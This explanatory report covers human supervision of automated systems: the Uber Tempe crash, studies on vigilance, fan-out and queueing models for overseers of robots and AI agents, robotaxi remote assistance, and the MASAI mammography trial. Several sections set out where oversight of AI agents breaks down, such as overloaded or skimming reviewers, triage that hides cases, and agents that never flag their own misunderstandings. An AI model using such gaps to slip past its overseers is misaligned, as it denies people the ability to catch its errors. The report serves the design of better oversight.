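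Until autumn 2017, each of Uber's test cars carried two people, one ready to take over the driving and one recording on a laptop what the system did. Uber then introduced a tablet that the driver could use herself and removed the second person, which let the company run more cars. The driver in the Tempe crash had started her training in the laptop role and began working alone on 25 October. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car, according to Fortune (2019).

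The tablet simplified the recording, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it. She also had nobody beside her to spot a hazard or object to her using the phone.

A camera filmed the driver, and Uber said that managers occasionally checked the videos, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the company's ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of the Tempe driver before the crash.

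Uber's Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 drivers, too few to watch everything. But with about 16 drivers each, the supervisors could have watched ten minutes of every driver's week in under three hours. If the driver's earlier trips were like her last one, almost any ten minutes would have revealed the problem.

It is tempting to blame the crash on one irresponsible employee. She broke a rule that she knew, and the show was already streaming before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. The NTSB names her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But Uber had trained her for at least three weeks, had never reprimanded her and had given her an award for her performance in late 2017. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, which gave her plenty of time to learn that the car usually managed without her. The NTSB describes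 her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency and lists Uber's poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing causes. (It also lists Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.)

### Why doing almost nothing is hard

*Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews 20 papers on drivers who supervise partly automated cars. It describes performance as an upside-down U, poor when a task demands either too much or too little. In one study on real roads, drivers had to intervene only once every 150 to 250 miles, which at 45 mph would be once every three to six hours.

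One experiment in the review put 184 people in a driving simulator for 35 minutes. Some drove manually, while others could switch on partial automation. Everyone answered questions before and after the drive about how engaged they felt. Engagement fell overall, but it fell significantly more when people used the automation. The experiment measured how drivers felt, not whether they would have missed a hazard. In experiments with a sudden hazard, the vigilance decrement commonly appears as drivers being slower to brake or swerve, both as the drive gets longer and compared with manual driving.

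Waiting slows people down in simpler tasks too. For *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. The autopilot changed the aircraft's speed, altitude or another setting at intervals of 8 to 92 seconds, and the volunteers judged whether each change followed a rule. They reacted more slowly after longer waits, with a difference of roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest. Their judgements were just as accurate after longer waits, but the analysis left out changes they didn't respond to, so it can't show whether long waits made them miss more.

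A quarter of a second would probably not have changed the outcome in Tempe, where the driver looked away for five seconds. The greater danger of an idle job may be that people find something else to do. McWilliams and Ward note that drivers are more likely to use a smartphone when the car is partly automated, though they left such studies out of their review. In the flight simulation described earlier, people missed the automation's failures when they had other tasks at the same time. The driver in Tempe had hardly any other tasks, but she had a television show playing.

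### A second person and shorter shifts

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months after the crash. When it resumed, it put two people back in each car, shortened their shifts and installed a new camera system. It also improved the software, left Volvo's emergency braking on and limited the tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Because Uber made these changes together, no one could tell from a better safety record afterwards which of them had helped.

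A second person helps most if the two people's lapses are unrelated. If each looked away 34% of the time, as the Tempe driver did, and their lapses were independent, nobody would be watching the road about 12% of the time. The figure would be higher if they chatted or if each relied on the other to watch, as the doctor, pharmacist and nurse did with the antibiotic overdose. It might be lower if company discouraged them from looking at a phone.

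The second person's duties also matter. Under the old protocol, that person worked on a laptop and might not have seen Herzberg either, although they would probably have noticed the television show. The second person now watches the road as well as recording events, and the driver no longer has to use the tablet.

Shorter shifts would probably have made no difference in Tempe. Uber had allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a compulsory break after four and a half, and later reduced this to four hours with a break after two. But the driver had been at the wheel for only about 45 minutes when she hit Herzberg, and the NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. The new limits should help with sleepiness and the strain of a long night, but they do little about the vigilance decrement, most of which occurs in the first half-hour. Having two people in the car swap roles every 20 or 30 minutes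 would address that problem better.

### Cameras that check where the driver looks

Uber's new camera system sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. It also sends a report to a supervisor, who watches the video and decides whether to act. With the old camera, a manager had to decide to check.

The chime might not have saved Herzberg by itself. The driver looked down about six seconds before impact, and braking had to begin about two seconds before impact to stop the car in time. A chime after three seconds would have left her one second to look up, recognise the danger and brake. A shorter delay would give drivers more time, but the chime would also sound whenever they checked a mirror slightly too long, and they may learn to ignore it as doctors ignore drug alerts. The supervisor's report would probably have helped more, because the 26.5-second glance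 occurred more than 23 minutes before the crash, which was enough time for somebody to call the driver and end the test.

A driver can also look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Ficarella and colleagues tested whether eye movements just before a change in the autopilot could predict whether a volunteer would respond quickly or slowly. Their best model was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Camera footage can show that a driver is watching television, but it is a poor guide to whether a driver who faces the road is checking it.

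Constant filming also gives an employer a detailed record of how its staff behave. Uber told investigators that it used the new system for coaching, but the same video could justify a dismissal. Companies raise the same problem of workplace surveillance when they plant test items to see what their overseers miss. The case for filming test drivers is stronger than for most office workers, because a driver's lapse can kill a stranger within seconds. Drivers might still accept the camera more readily if the company limited how long it kept the video and who could see it.

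### Giving work back when attention drops

A chime gets the driver to look back at the road, but the job stays just as dull. Adaptive automation changes the job by moving tasks between the machine and the operator depending on the operator's state.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tried this with 14 Italian air traffic controllers. Each wore scalp electrodes and supervised two 45-minute simulations of traffic at Munich airport, in random order. In one, the automation stayed at its highest level throughout. In the other, a program calculated a vigilance score from the controller's brain waves and used it to set the automation to high or low every five minutes. At the low level, controllers had to accept incoming aircraft by hand, deal with predicted conflicts and answer questions about the traffic. The screen also highlighted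 aircraft they had not looked at for a while.

| | Constant high automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time at low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in score from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |

Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation. Questionnaires showed no significant differences in workload or mind-wandering, which is not surprising with only 14 people.

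The experiment's main weakness is that it judged the system by the same brain-wave score that controlled it. To calibrate the score, the researchers recorded each controller during 15 minutes of monitoring. They counted the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low vigilance, but they also asked the controller two questions during the first five. The score may therefore partly reflect whether a controller had something to do. If so, it would rise whenever the program handed over some work, even if the controller was no better at spotting a problem.

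Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure performance, since the controllers had almost nothing to do under full automation. They could have measured it by planting failures in the automation. They also acknowledge that they had no comparison in which the automation changed at random times, so it's unclear whether the brain signals added anything. A fixed schedule, such as ten minutes of manual work in every half-hour, might do as well without electrodes. Four of the ten researchers, including the lead author, worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented the method behind the score.

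The eye-tracking data are another reason not to treat activity as a sign of scrutiny. Under constant high automation, controllers moved their gaze to new points more often, about 4.6 times a second instead of 4.3, but they were slower to look at new aircraft.

Adaptive automation would need a different design in a car. A controller can take on some extra work while the rest of the system keeps running, but suddenly handing the steering to a distracted driver could cause a crash. Scheduling stretches of manual driving in advance, with automatic emergency braking left on, would be safer.

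### Routing decisions by the overseer's load

Other overseers alternate between quiet and hectic periods. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes a system for a submarine sailor who tracks nearby vessels, helps plan the use of weapons and monitors the security of nearly a thousand networked devices. An AI system would investigate unusual network activity and write out its reasoning for the sailor to review, but it would write faster than anyone could read.

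The usual solution is to triage cases by risk, using the AI system's confidence to help decide which ones a person sees. Conklin and colleagues would add an estimate of how much attention the sailor can spare, based on data the submarine already records. More than 15 nearby vessels, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour, or travel at periscope depth would each count as high load.

As the estimated load rose, the AI system would handle more cases by itself and log them. The sailor would see only the riskiest cases, each with one step of the reasoning highlighted instead of the whole argument. If the submarine had a connection, the system could also pass difficult cases to specialists on shore. A separate estimate of exposure to attack would make the system show the sailor more cases whenever outside connections were active. For example, minor alerts would wait while the crew was evading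 a torpedo with no outside connection.

The paper reports no test of this system. Conklin and colleagues call their central claim, that the submarine's data can predict when people get worse at reviewing, a hypothesis. They say the thresholds still need to be calibrated against records of how well people review.

The proposal avoids recording anyone's brain or eyes, which Conklin and colleagues consider invasive and impractical on a submarine. As a result, the system estimates the load on the whole room and can't distinguish a well-rested sailor from one who has barely slept. They acknowledge that the system could disadvantage people whose normal capacity differs from what it assumes. A more personal estimate would be fairer in that respect but would require closer surveillance.

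They also warn that a sailor who sees the AI system handle more and more cases may start approving the rest without checking, and that the system could hide a real attack. They propose keeping every hidden case for a later audit and requiring the sailor to review a sample of cases at regular intervals.

A more basic problem is that the proposal treats low load as spare capacity. When the submarine is deep and few vessels are nearby, the system sends the sailor more cases, with fuller reasoning. By that measure, the driver in Tempe had spare capacity. The extra cases might keep a bored sailor alert, as the manual work may have done for the air traffic controllers, or the sailor might just click through them. Conklin and colleagues could test this by including known faults in the compulsory reviews and comparing how many of them sailors catch in quiet and busy periods.

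## One person supervising many robots or agents

The test driver in Tempe supervised one car and had almost nothing to do. Someone who supervises several machines remotely has more to do. This arrangement also costs less per machine, so companies that run robots, driverless taxis or AI agents want each overseer to supervise as many as possible. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise before performance falls.

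### Calculating fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it keeps working acceptably while nobody attends to it. The interaction time is how long a person then needs to set it going again. If *NT* is the neglect time and *IT* the interaction time, each robot goes through a cycle of *NT* + *IT* and needs the person for *IT* of it. The fan-out is the number of such robots that would fill the person's time:

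*FO* = (*NT* + *IT*) ÷ *IT* = *NT* ÷ *IT* + 1

A robot that works alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention takes up 2 minutes in every 12, so one person can run six of them.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that neglect time depends on the interface as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood note in *Fan-out* that shorter interactions also raise fan-out. In the example, either halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time raises the fan-out from 6 to 11. But an overseer's interaction is often a check, and halving it by reading less raises the calculated fan-out without raising the number of robots or agents the overseer can check properly.

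Six robots would keep the person busy every minute, and they fit only if they need help strictly in turn. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this waiting time, *WT*, to the formula:

*FO* = *NT* ÷ (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With 3 minutes of waiting, the fan-out (the number of robots one person can supervise) falls from six to three. Drones in one simulation waited because the operator was busy with another drone, needed time to get back into the problem, or hadn't noticed that anything was wrong. Waiting reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and the operator's loss of situation awareness was the main cause.

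The problem with this formula is that the waiting time depends on the number of robots. The table assumes that individual times vary at random around the same averages of 10 and 2 minutes, and that the person helps one robot at a time.

| Robots | Average wait | Share of time the person is busy | Fan-out if this wait goes into the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 minutes | 47% | 4.6 |
| 4 | 1.3 minutes | 60% | 4.0 |
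| 6 | 2.8 minutes | 81% | 3.1 |

A company that measured waiting times with six robots would conclude that one person can run three, but if it measured them with three robots, it would conclude that one person can run four or five. The number measured and the number one person can run match at four robots. Running four leaves the person free 40% of the time, which lets them respond promptly.

### Why delays grow so fast near full load

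The same thing happens when the work arrives as a stream of decisions. Suppose an overseer can make *μ* decisions an hour and *λ* requests arrive. In the simplest model, the single-server queue, the average time in hours between a request's arrival and its decision is

*W* = 1 ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

For an overseer who can make 40 decisions an hour, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of open requests |
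|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 75% | 6 minutes | 3 |
| 36 | 90% | 15 minutes | 9 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 1 hour | 39 |

Going from 36 to 39 requests an hour adds about 8% to the work but quadruples the delay, because the overseer can only clear a backlog with spare capacity. If ten extra requests arrive together, an overseer who can handle 40 an hour and normally gets 30 will catch up in about an hour. One who normally gets 39 has room for only one more each hour, so catching up takes about ten hours.

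All three rows satisfy the capacity condition, which shows that an overseer needs a margin beyond having enough time on average. The size of that margin depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, decision times vary a lot around an average of 90 seconds, no request expires, and the overseer never tires. Waits would be half as long if every decision took exactly 90 seconds, and longer if requests came in bunches. The formula also assumes that the queue has reached a steady state, which takes many shifts when the overseer is this close to full load. An overseer who starts each morning with an empty queue would have delays of less than an hour.

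With 39 requests an hour, cutting the time the overseer spends on each decision from 90 seconds to 60 would reduce the average delay from an hour to about three minutes. The overseer is therefore most tempted to skim when nearly overloaded.

### Switching, false alarms and changing fleets

The basic formula for fan-out assumes that a person can switch from one robot to the next without losing any time. If it takes a minute to recall what each robot was doing, the interaction time in the first example rises from 2 minutes to 3, and the fan-out drops from 6 to about 4. False alarms also use up attention, and *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) criticises the usual measure for ignoring them.

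The formula also assumes that somebody knows when a robot needs help. This holds if the robot stops and signals for help, but not if it keeps going in the wrong direction. To find such a fault, the overseer has to check each robot from time to time, which takes attention even when nothing is wrong.

Fleets also change size, for example when robots break down or a colleague hands over theirs before a break. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), 34 people watched seven-second clips of drones flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through, and the participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. Sixteen of them saw 4 to 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 saw 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

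Small changes in the number of drones made little difference to accuracy. But when the number rose by eight, people were less accurate than those who had just seen a clip with the same number, and when it fell by eight, they were more accurate. After a small decrease, people tended to rate their workload as no lower, or even higher, than if the number had stayed the same, as though the earlier effort had carried over. This effect on workload ratings disappeared after large changes.

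Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger jumps would shift workload further from its normal level. In their ratings, the shifts instead got smaller as the jumps got bigger, but they count the prediction as supported because large changes seem to "reset" the person. The accuracy result is more useful, although it comes from few people and very short clips. It suggests that an overseer who takes over a colleague's machines should receive them a few at a time.

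### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested much larger fleets in its OFFSET programme. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that one team's system was meant to let a single operator deploy and monitor up to 250 vehicles. At the final exercise in November 2021, the team had up to 183 small drones and ground robots, plus simulated ones, at a mock town on an army base. The robots searched buildings for coded tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and people to find. One "swarm commander" at a time directed them through a virtual-reality headset.

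Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and counted 60 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 as overload. Estimated workload reached that level in 8 of the 12 shifts with data, but in only 377 of 12,181 estimates (3.1%), or about half an hour out of 17 hours.

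Some periods were busier than the average. On the day official visitors came, the commander wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible. During the 35 minutes the visitors watched, 16% of the estimates were above the line, compared with 5% for the rest of the shift.

The longest overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Network trouble had kept the real fleet on the ground, and the commander was struggling to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles while the system kept failing, so the size of the fleet was not the cause. Both commanders also said that choosing individual vehicles by hand added to their workload. One had to do this when the software could not reliably tell real drones from simulated ones, and knew that launching a real one by mistake could hurt the crew on the ground.

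One person could direct so many robots partly because the commander mostly gave orders such as "search this building", and the software chose the vehicles, planned their routes and brought them back when their batteries ran low. The opening plan on the visitors' day used eight such orders for 91 real vehicles, so the commander had eight jobs to supervise. Whenever the software failed, the commander had to supervise vehicles individually, and the fan-out fell sharply. The commander also had help from people who watched for safety problems, changed batteries and kept the network running.

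The overload figures are uncertain. Adams and colleagues could not fit an eye tracker inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload from a model of a different task, in which one person supervised a single aircraft. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimates of physical effort. Only two commanders took part, and both had helped to build the system, so a newly trained operator might have struggled more. The study shows that an expert can keep a large swarm working through a mission, but it did not measure how many problems the commanders failed to notice, so it does not show that an expert can oversee the swarm.

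On the last day, the two commanders worked together, each in charge of half the area. The one whose workload the team recorded stayed below the overload line throughout and found the shift easier. The other found it harder, because the two had to tell each other what they were doing and work out who had caused events near the boundary. So a second overseer adds less than a full person's capacity if the two have to coordinate.

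### Remote help for driverless taxis

Robotaxi companies have the most experience of sharing human assistants among vehicles on public roads. When a driverless taxi's software has low confidence about what to do, such as how to pass a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The assistant answers or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself.

Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. By the basic formula, that rate of assistance allows a fan-out of 25 to 50. Cruise's staffing would have kept its assistants busy 30% to 80% of the time, which leaves some of the margin required by the queue model. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for some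 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At that ratio, each car can take up at most 84 seconds of an assistant's time per hour, or more if some cars are parked.

Both companies published these figures in response to criticism, and neither figure shows how often an assistant gave a wrong answer. The figures also reveal little about days when many cars need help at once. The queue model assumes that requests are independent, but cars in the same city share weather, roads and an electricity supply.

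On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. If 43 cars each need 30 seconds of help from one assistant at the same moment, the last one waits 21 minutes.

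Assistants who share a single queue can handle requests that arrive close together, because somebody is usually free, but sharing a queue helps little when cars across the whole city need help at once. A company can call in extra staff or decide in advance what the cars should do while they wait for an answer. For example, a car could pull over so that it doesn't block a junction and cause a traffic jam.

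### When an agent should ask

Office workers who run several AI agents also have to divide their attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which may be in the records of earlier orders or known only to the manager.

Their model divides time into periods. In each one, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing information, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while the question is pending. If a later search finds the answer, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available in each period with a fixed probability, *a*, and answers at most one question per period. Each search, notification, answer and period of delay has a cost, and the aim is to minimize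 the total.

Searching becomes less promising each time it fails. If *p* is the probability that the records contain the answer and *α* is the probability that one search finds it when it is there, the chance of success after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, but after two failures the third has only a 14% chance, so at some point the agent should stop searching and ask.

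Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with plenty of other work should sometimes ask its manager a question immediately, even though it could do other work first and might find the answer itself. Searching for the answer delays the other work, whereas the agent can keep working while the manager answers. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent has one period of work left, the manager is available half the time, and the records contain the answer half the time. Asking at once finishes the task three-quarters of a period sooner on average than searching first. But the manager has to answer in 75% of cases instead of 50%, and the total cost falls only from 3.60 to 3.55. If notifying the manager cost just over 10% more than they assume, searching first would be better. Their rule therefore requires an accurate figure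 for the cost of interrupting someone, which most organisations would have to guess.

When several agents have questions, the manager must also decide which to answer first. A fixed ranking of tasks cannot always give the right order, because a third task can change which of two the manager should answer. Suppose task A is urgent but the records probably contain its answer, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there. With only these two, the manager should answer A. If a third task arrives that only the manager can resolve, the manager should answer B and let A's agent search the records, because that agent will probably find the answer and leave the manager free for the third task.

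Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut. A program calculates the lowest possible penalty for each task on its own and for each pair of tasks that share the manager, which shows how much sharing adds for each pair. For example, if two agents are stuck and the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. If each period of delay to that task carries a penalty of 1, sharing adds 2. The program sums these added penalties to estimate the penalty for each possible next step, and chooses the step with the lowest estimate.

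In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, this policy cost on average 0.07% more than the best possible plan, 18% less than always asking, and 29% less than searching once before asking. A simpler policy that weighed each task separately and ignored the sharing was only about 1% worse. The gap grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so the extra calculation matters mainly for someone supervising many agents. When actual AI agents carried out purchasing tasks with a scripted manager, the policy made no difference if the manager was always available and searching was expensive. It saved 11% over the simpler policy if the manager was rarely available, but results varied widely across the ten trials, so they are weak evidence for the exact size.

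The manager in this model always gives the right answer, however many questions came before. Switching between purchases takes no time, and the tenth interruption is no more disruptive than the first. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real people check in for a while and answer several questions at once, and that agents sometimes guess. The guessing matters more for oversight. Each agent in the model knows exactly what it doesn't know and never acts without the answer, but an agent that misunderstands its instructions will not ask about them, so an overseer who only answers questions will not find out about the mistake. The overseer could use time saved by better scheduling to check the agents that have no questions.

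### What is known about people with several agents

There is little evidence on people who already supervise several agents. Wang and colleagues cite research on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which users ran several agents at once and stepped in to clarify, review or correct. They also cite an internal study at Anthropic in which employees built tools to sort the competing requests from their agents. These reports show that the problem exists, but not how many agents one person can handle.

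Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers for *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026). People whose jobs required a lot of oversight of AI reported about 12% more mental fatigue than those whose jobs required little. Self-reported productivity rose with the number of AI tools people used, up to three, then fell. This doesn't establish a fan-out of three for AI agents, because a tool isn't the same as an agent, people judge their own productivity poorly, and those who use four or more tools may have more demanding jobs to begin with.

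There is probably no single limit on how many robots or agents one person can supervise. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) compare the problem with span of control, the number of employees one manager can supervise. That number varies with the work and with how serious mistakes are. They say it is crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee with few errors and without excessive fatigue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists ways that groups of agents can fail, including when oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

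Some companies already adjust the protocol when people are short of time. According to Wang and colleagues, when staffing is tight, the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can change the thresholds at which its customer-service agents pass a case to a person. This keeps the queue short, but it means that whether a complaint reaches a person may depend on the day it arrives. A later audit of the skipped cases, like the one proposed for the submarine, would show what the company had missed.

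Employers could also measure fan-out directly by giving people two, four or eight agents to supervise and planting test items to see what share of the faults each person catches. The fan-out is the largest number of agents a person can supervise before that share drops.

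## Deciding how many people read a mammogram

European breast screening programmes have long had two doctors check the same mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, whereas companies that run fleets of robots try to have one person oversee many machines. The programmes regularly invite healthy women for screening. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, looks for signs of cancer and either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests.

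In double reading, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a consensus meeting can settle difficult cases. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a pooled analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, the second radiologist reads about 2,300 women's mammograms for each extra cancer found. European guidelines still recommend double reading, but many countries don't have enough breast radiologists to sustain it.

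The two readings are not always independent. Germany's programme requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In Skåne, southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see what the first decided.

### One reader or two

In double reading, two radiologists read every scan, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a protocol that allocates readers by risk. A program called Transpara gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist reads scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

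Suppose the program gives a woman's scan a score of 3. The scan goes onto a list for single reading, where the radiologist can see the score before opening the images. The program marks suspicious spots only on scans that score 8 or more, so the radiologist reads this one without marks. The radiologist can clear the woman, recall her or refer the scan to a consensus meeting. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 4,247 had a score of 3. Radiologists recalled 30 of them, and one of those 30 had cancer.

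Another woman's scan scores 9.9. It needs two readers, and the program also flags it as extra high risk because it is in the top 1%. The first radiologist looks at the images without marks, then switches the marks on. Each mark has its own score from 1 to 98. A second radiologist then reads the scan. Their instructions are to recall the woman unless the flag is obviously wrong. Of the first 490 women with this flag, radiologists recalled 189, and 136 of those had cancer.

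The table shows how unevenly the cancers were spread. The last column assumes, as Lång and colleagues do, that a radiologist reads 50 scans an hour.

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Scans per cancer | One reader's time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 | About 100 hours |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 | About 4 hours |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 | About 17 minutes |

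A second reader of the low-risk scans could add only the cancers that the first had missed, and would probably need even longer to find each one. It's fair to ask whether anyone should read these scans at all, since they made up three-quarters of the total but contained 6 of the 244 cancers found. Radiologists also recalled 253 women from this group who turned out not to have cancer. Lång and colleagues kept a human reader partly because the law is unclear about software that clears patients by itself. A human reader can also act on a lump that the woman has reported but the images don't show.

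The protocol deliberately uses the prevalence effect. A radiologist who knows that cancer is very unlikely should be less willing to recall a woman, which avoids false alarms, and one who knows that the scan is high-risk should be more willing, which avoids misses. In signal detection terms, the radiologist uses the score to set the criterion, which is sensible as long as the score is right.

### Results for 106,000 women

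*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for everyone in the trial. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, 172 declined to take part. After the radiographer had taken the images, the hospital's image system randomly assigned the other women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. Neither the women nor the radiographers knew who was in which group.

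The radiologists did know, because they could see the scores. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's scans to read. This prevented the best readers from choosing one group.

As a safety check, the researchers could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading normally found about 5 per 1,000 in this programme. After 80,000 women had been screened, AI-supported reading had found 6.1 per 1,000 and double reading 5.1, so the researchers continued the trial.

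| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers in the following two years | 82 | 93 |

The number of readings fell by 44%. At 50 scans an hour, that would save radiologists about 970 hours, though nobody measured the time saved. Radiologists found 29% more cancers (confidence interval 9% to 51%), and the false alarm rate hardly changed.

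The trial changed two things at once, so it doesn't show that a second reader is useless. Most scans had one reader instead of two, but that reader also had a risk score from the software and, for the more suspicious scans, marks. The scores and marks may have helped the remaining reader find many more cancers than the missing readers would have found. Two radiologists with the same software might have found even more. The trial supports the combination of single reading and software, so a hospital that adopted single reading without the software could not rely on its results.

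Detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more. The difference may be due to chance, but if radiologists did come to trust the software more, they could also become slower to notice its mistakes.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

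An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The MASAI researchers chose the rate of interval cancers as their main measure, so they had to wait at least two years after the last woman's scan.

The number of cancers found can't show on its own that less reading is safe. Doctors do further tests only on the women they recall, so nobody knows on the day of screening how many cancers they missed. A new protocol could find 80 more slow-growing cancers, miss 20 more fast-growing ones, and still have a higher detection rate. The fast-growing ones are likely to cause symptoms within two years, and cancers diagnosed between screenings (interval cancers) tend to have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

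The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* summarises the final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading and 1.76 with double reading. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports this as 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference is only 11 cases and could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

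The researchers aimed only to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, the limit they had set in advance for accepting AI-supported reading, and they narrowly succeeded. An increase of 18% would have meant about 17 more interval cancers in a group of this size.

This margin is more generous than it looks, because many interval cancers are not mistakes. Some grow quickly after the screening, and others don't show up on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37, or 31%. If the share was the same in Sweden, about 29 of the 93 interval cancers after double reading were visible cancers that both readers missed. A 20% increase in interval cancers would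 be about 19 more cases. If all 19 were visible cancers, avoidable misses would have risen by nearly two-thirds and the protocol would still have been within the margin.

The other results make such a large increase unlikely. Women in the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These numbers are also small, but all three differences favour the AI group.

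Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found. It was 80.5% with AI-supported reading and 73.8% with double reading, and this difference is harder to attribute to chance. But the AI-supported group also had 65 more known cancers, because screening found 76 more and only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Apart from any due to chance, these 65 were either cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening or cancers that would never have troubled the woman. Finding the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment.

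The types of cancer do not show which kind was more common. Radiologists found no more of the lowest-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the biggest increase was in the lowest grade (100 compared with 67). Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

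The results may also depend on the trial's setting. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes that the trial tested one AI system with one type of X-ray machine in one country, and that the radiologists were fairly experienced. Several Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI-supported reading.

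### Why a trial could answer the question

Breast screening suits such a test unusually well. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes a small piece of tissue, shows whether a recalled woman has cancer, and the cancer registry later reveals most of the cases that screening missed. The task was also stable, because radiologists looked at the same kinds of image throughout and the researchers used a single version of the software.

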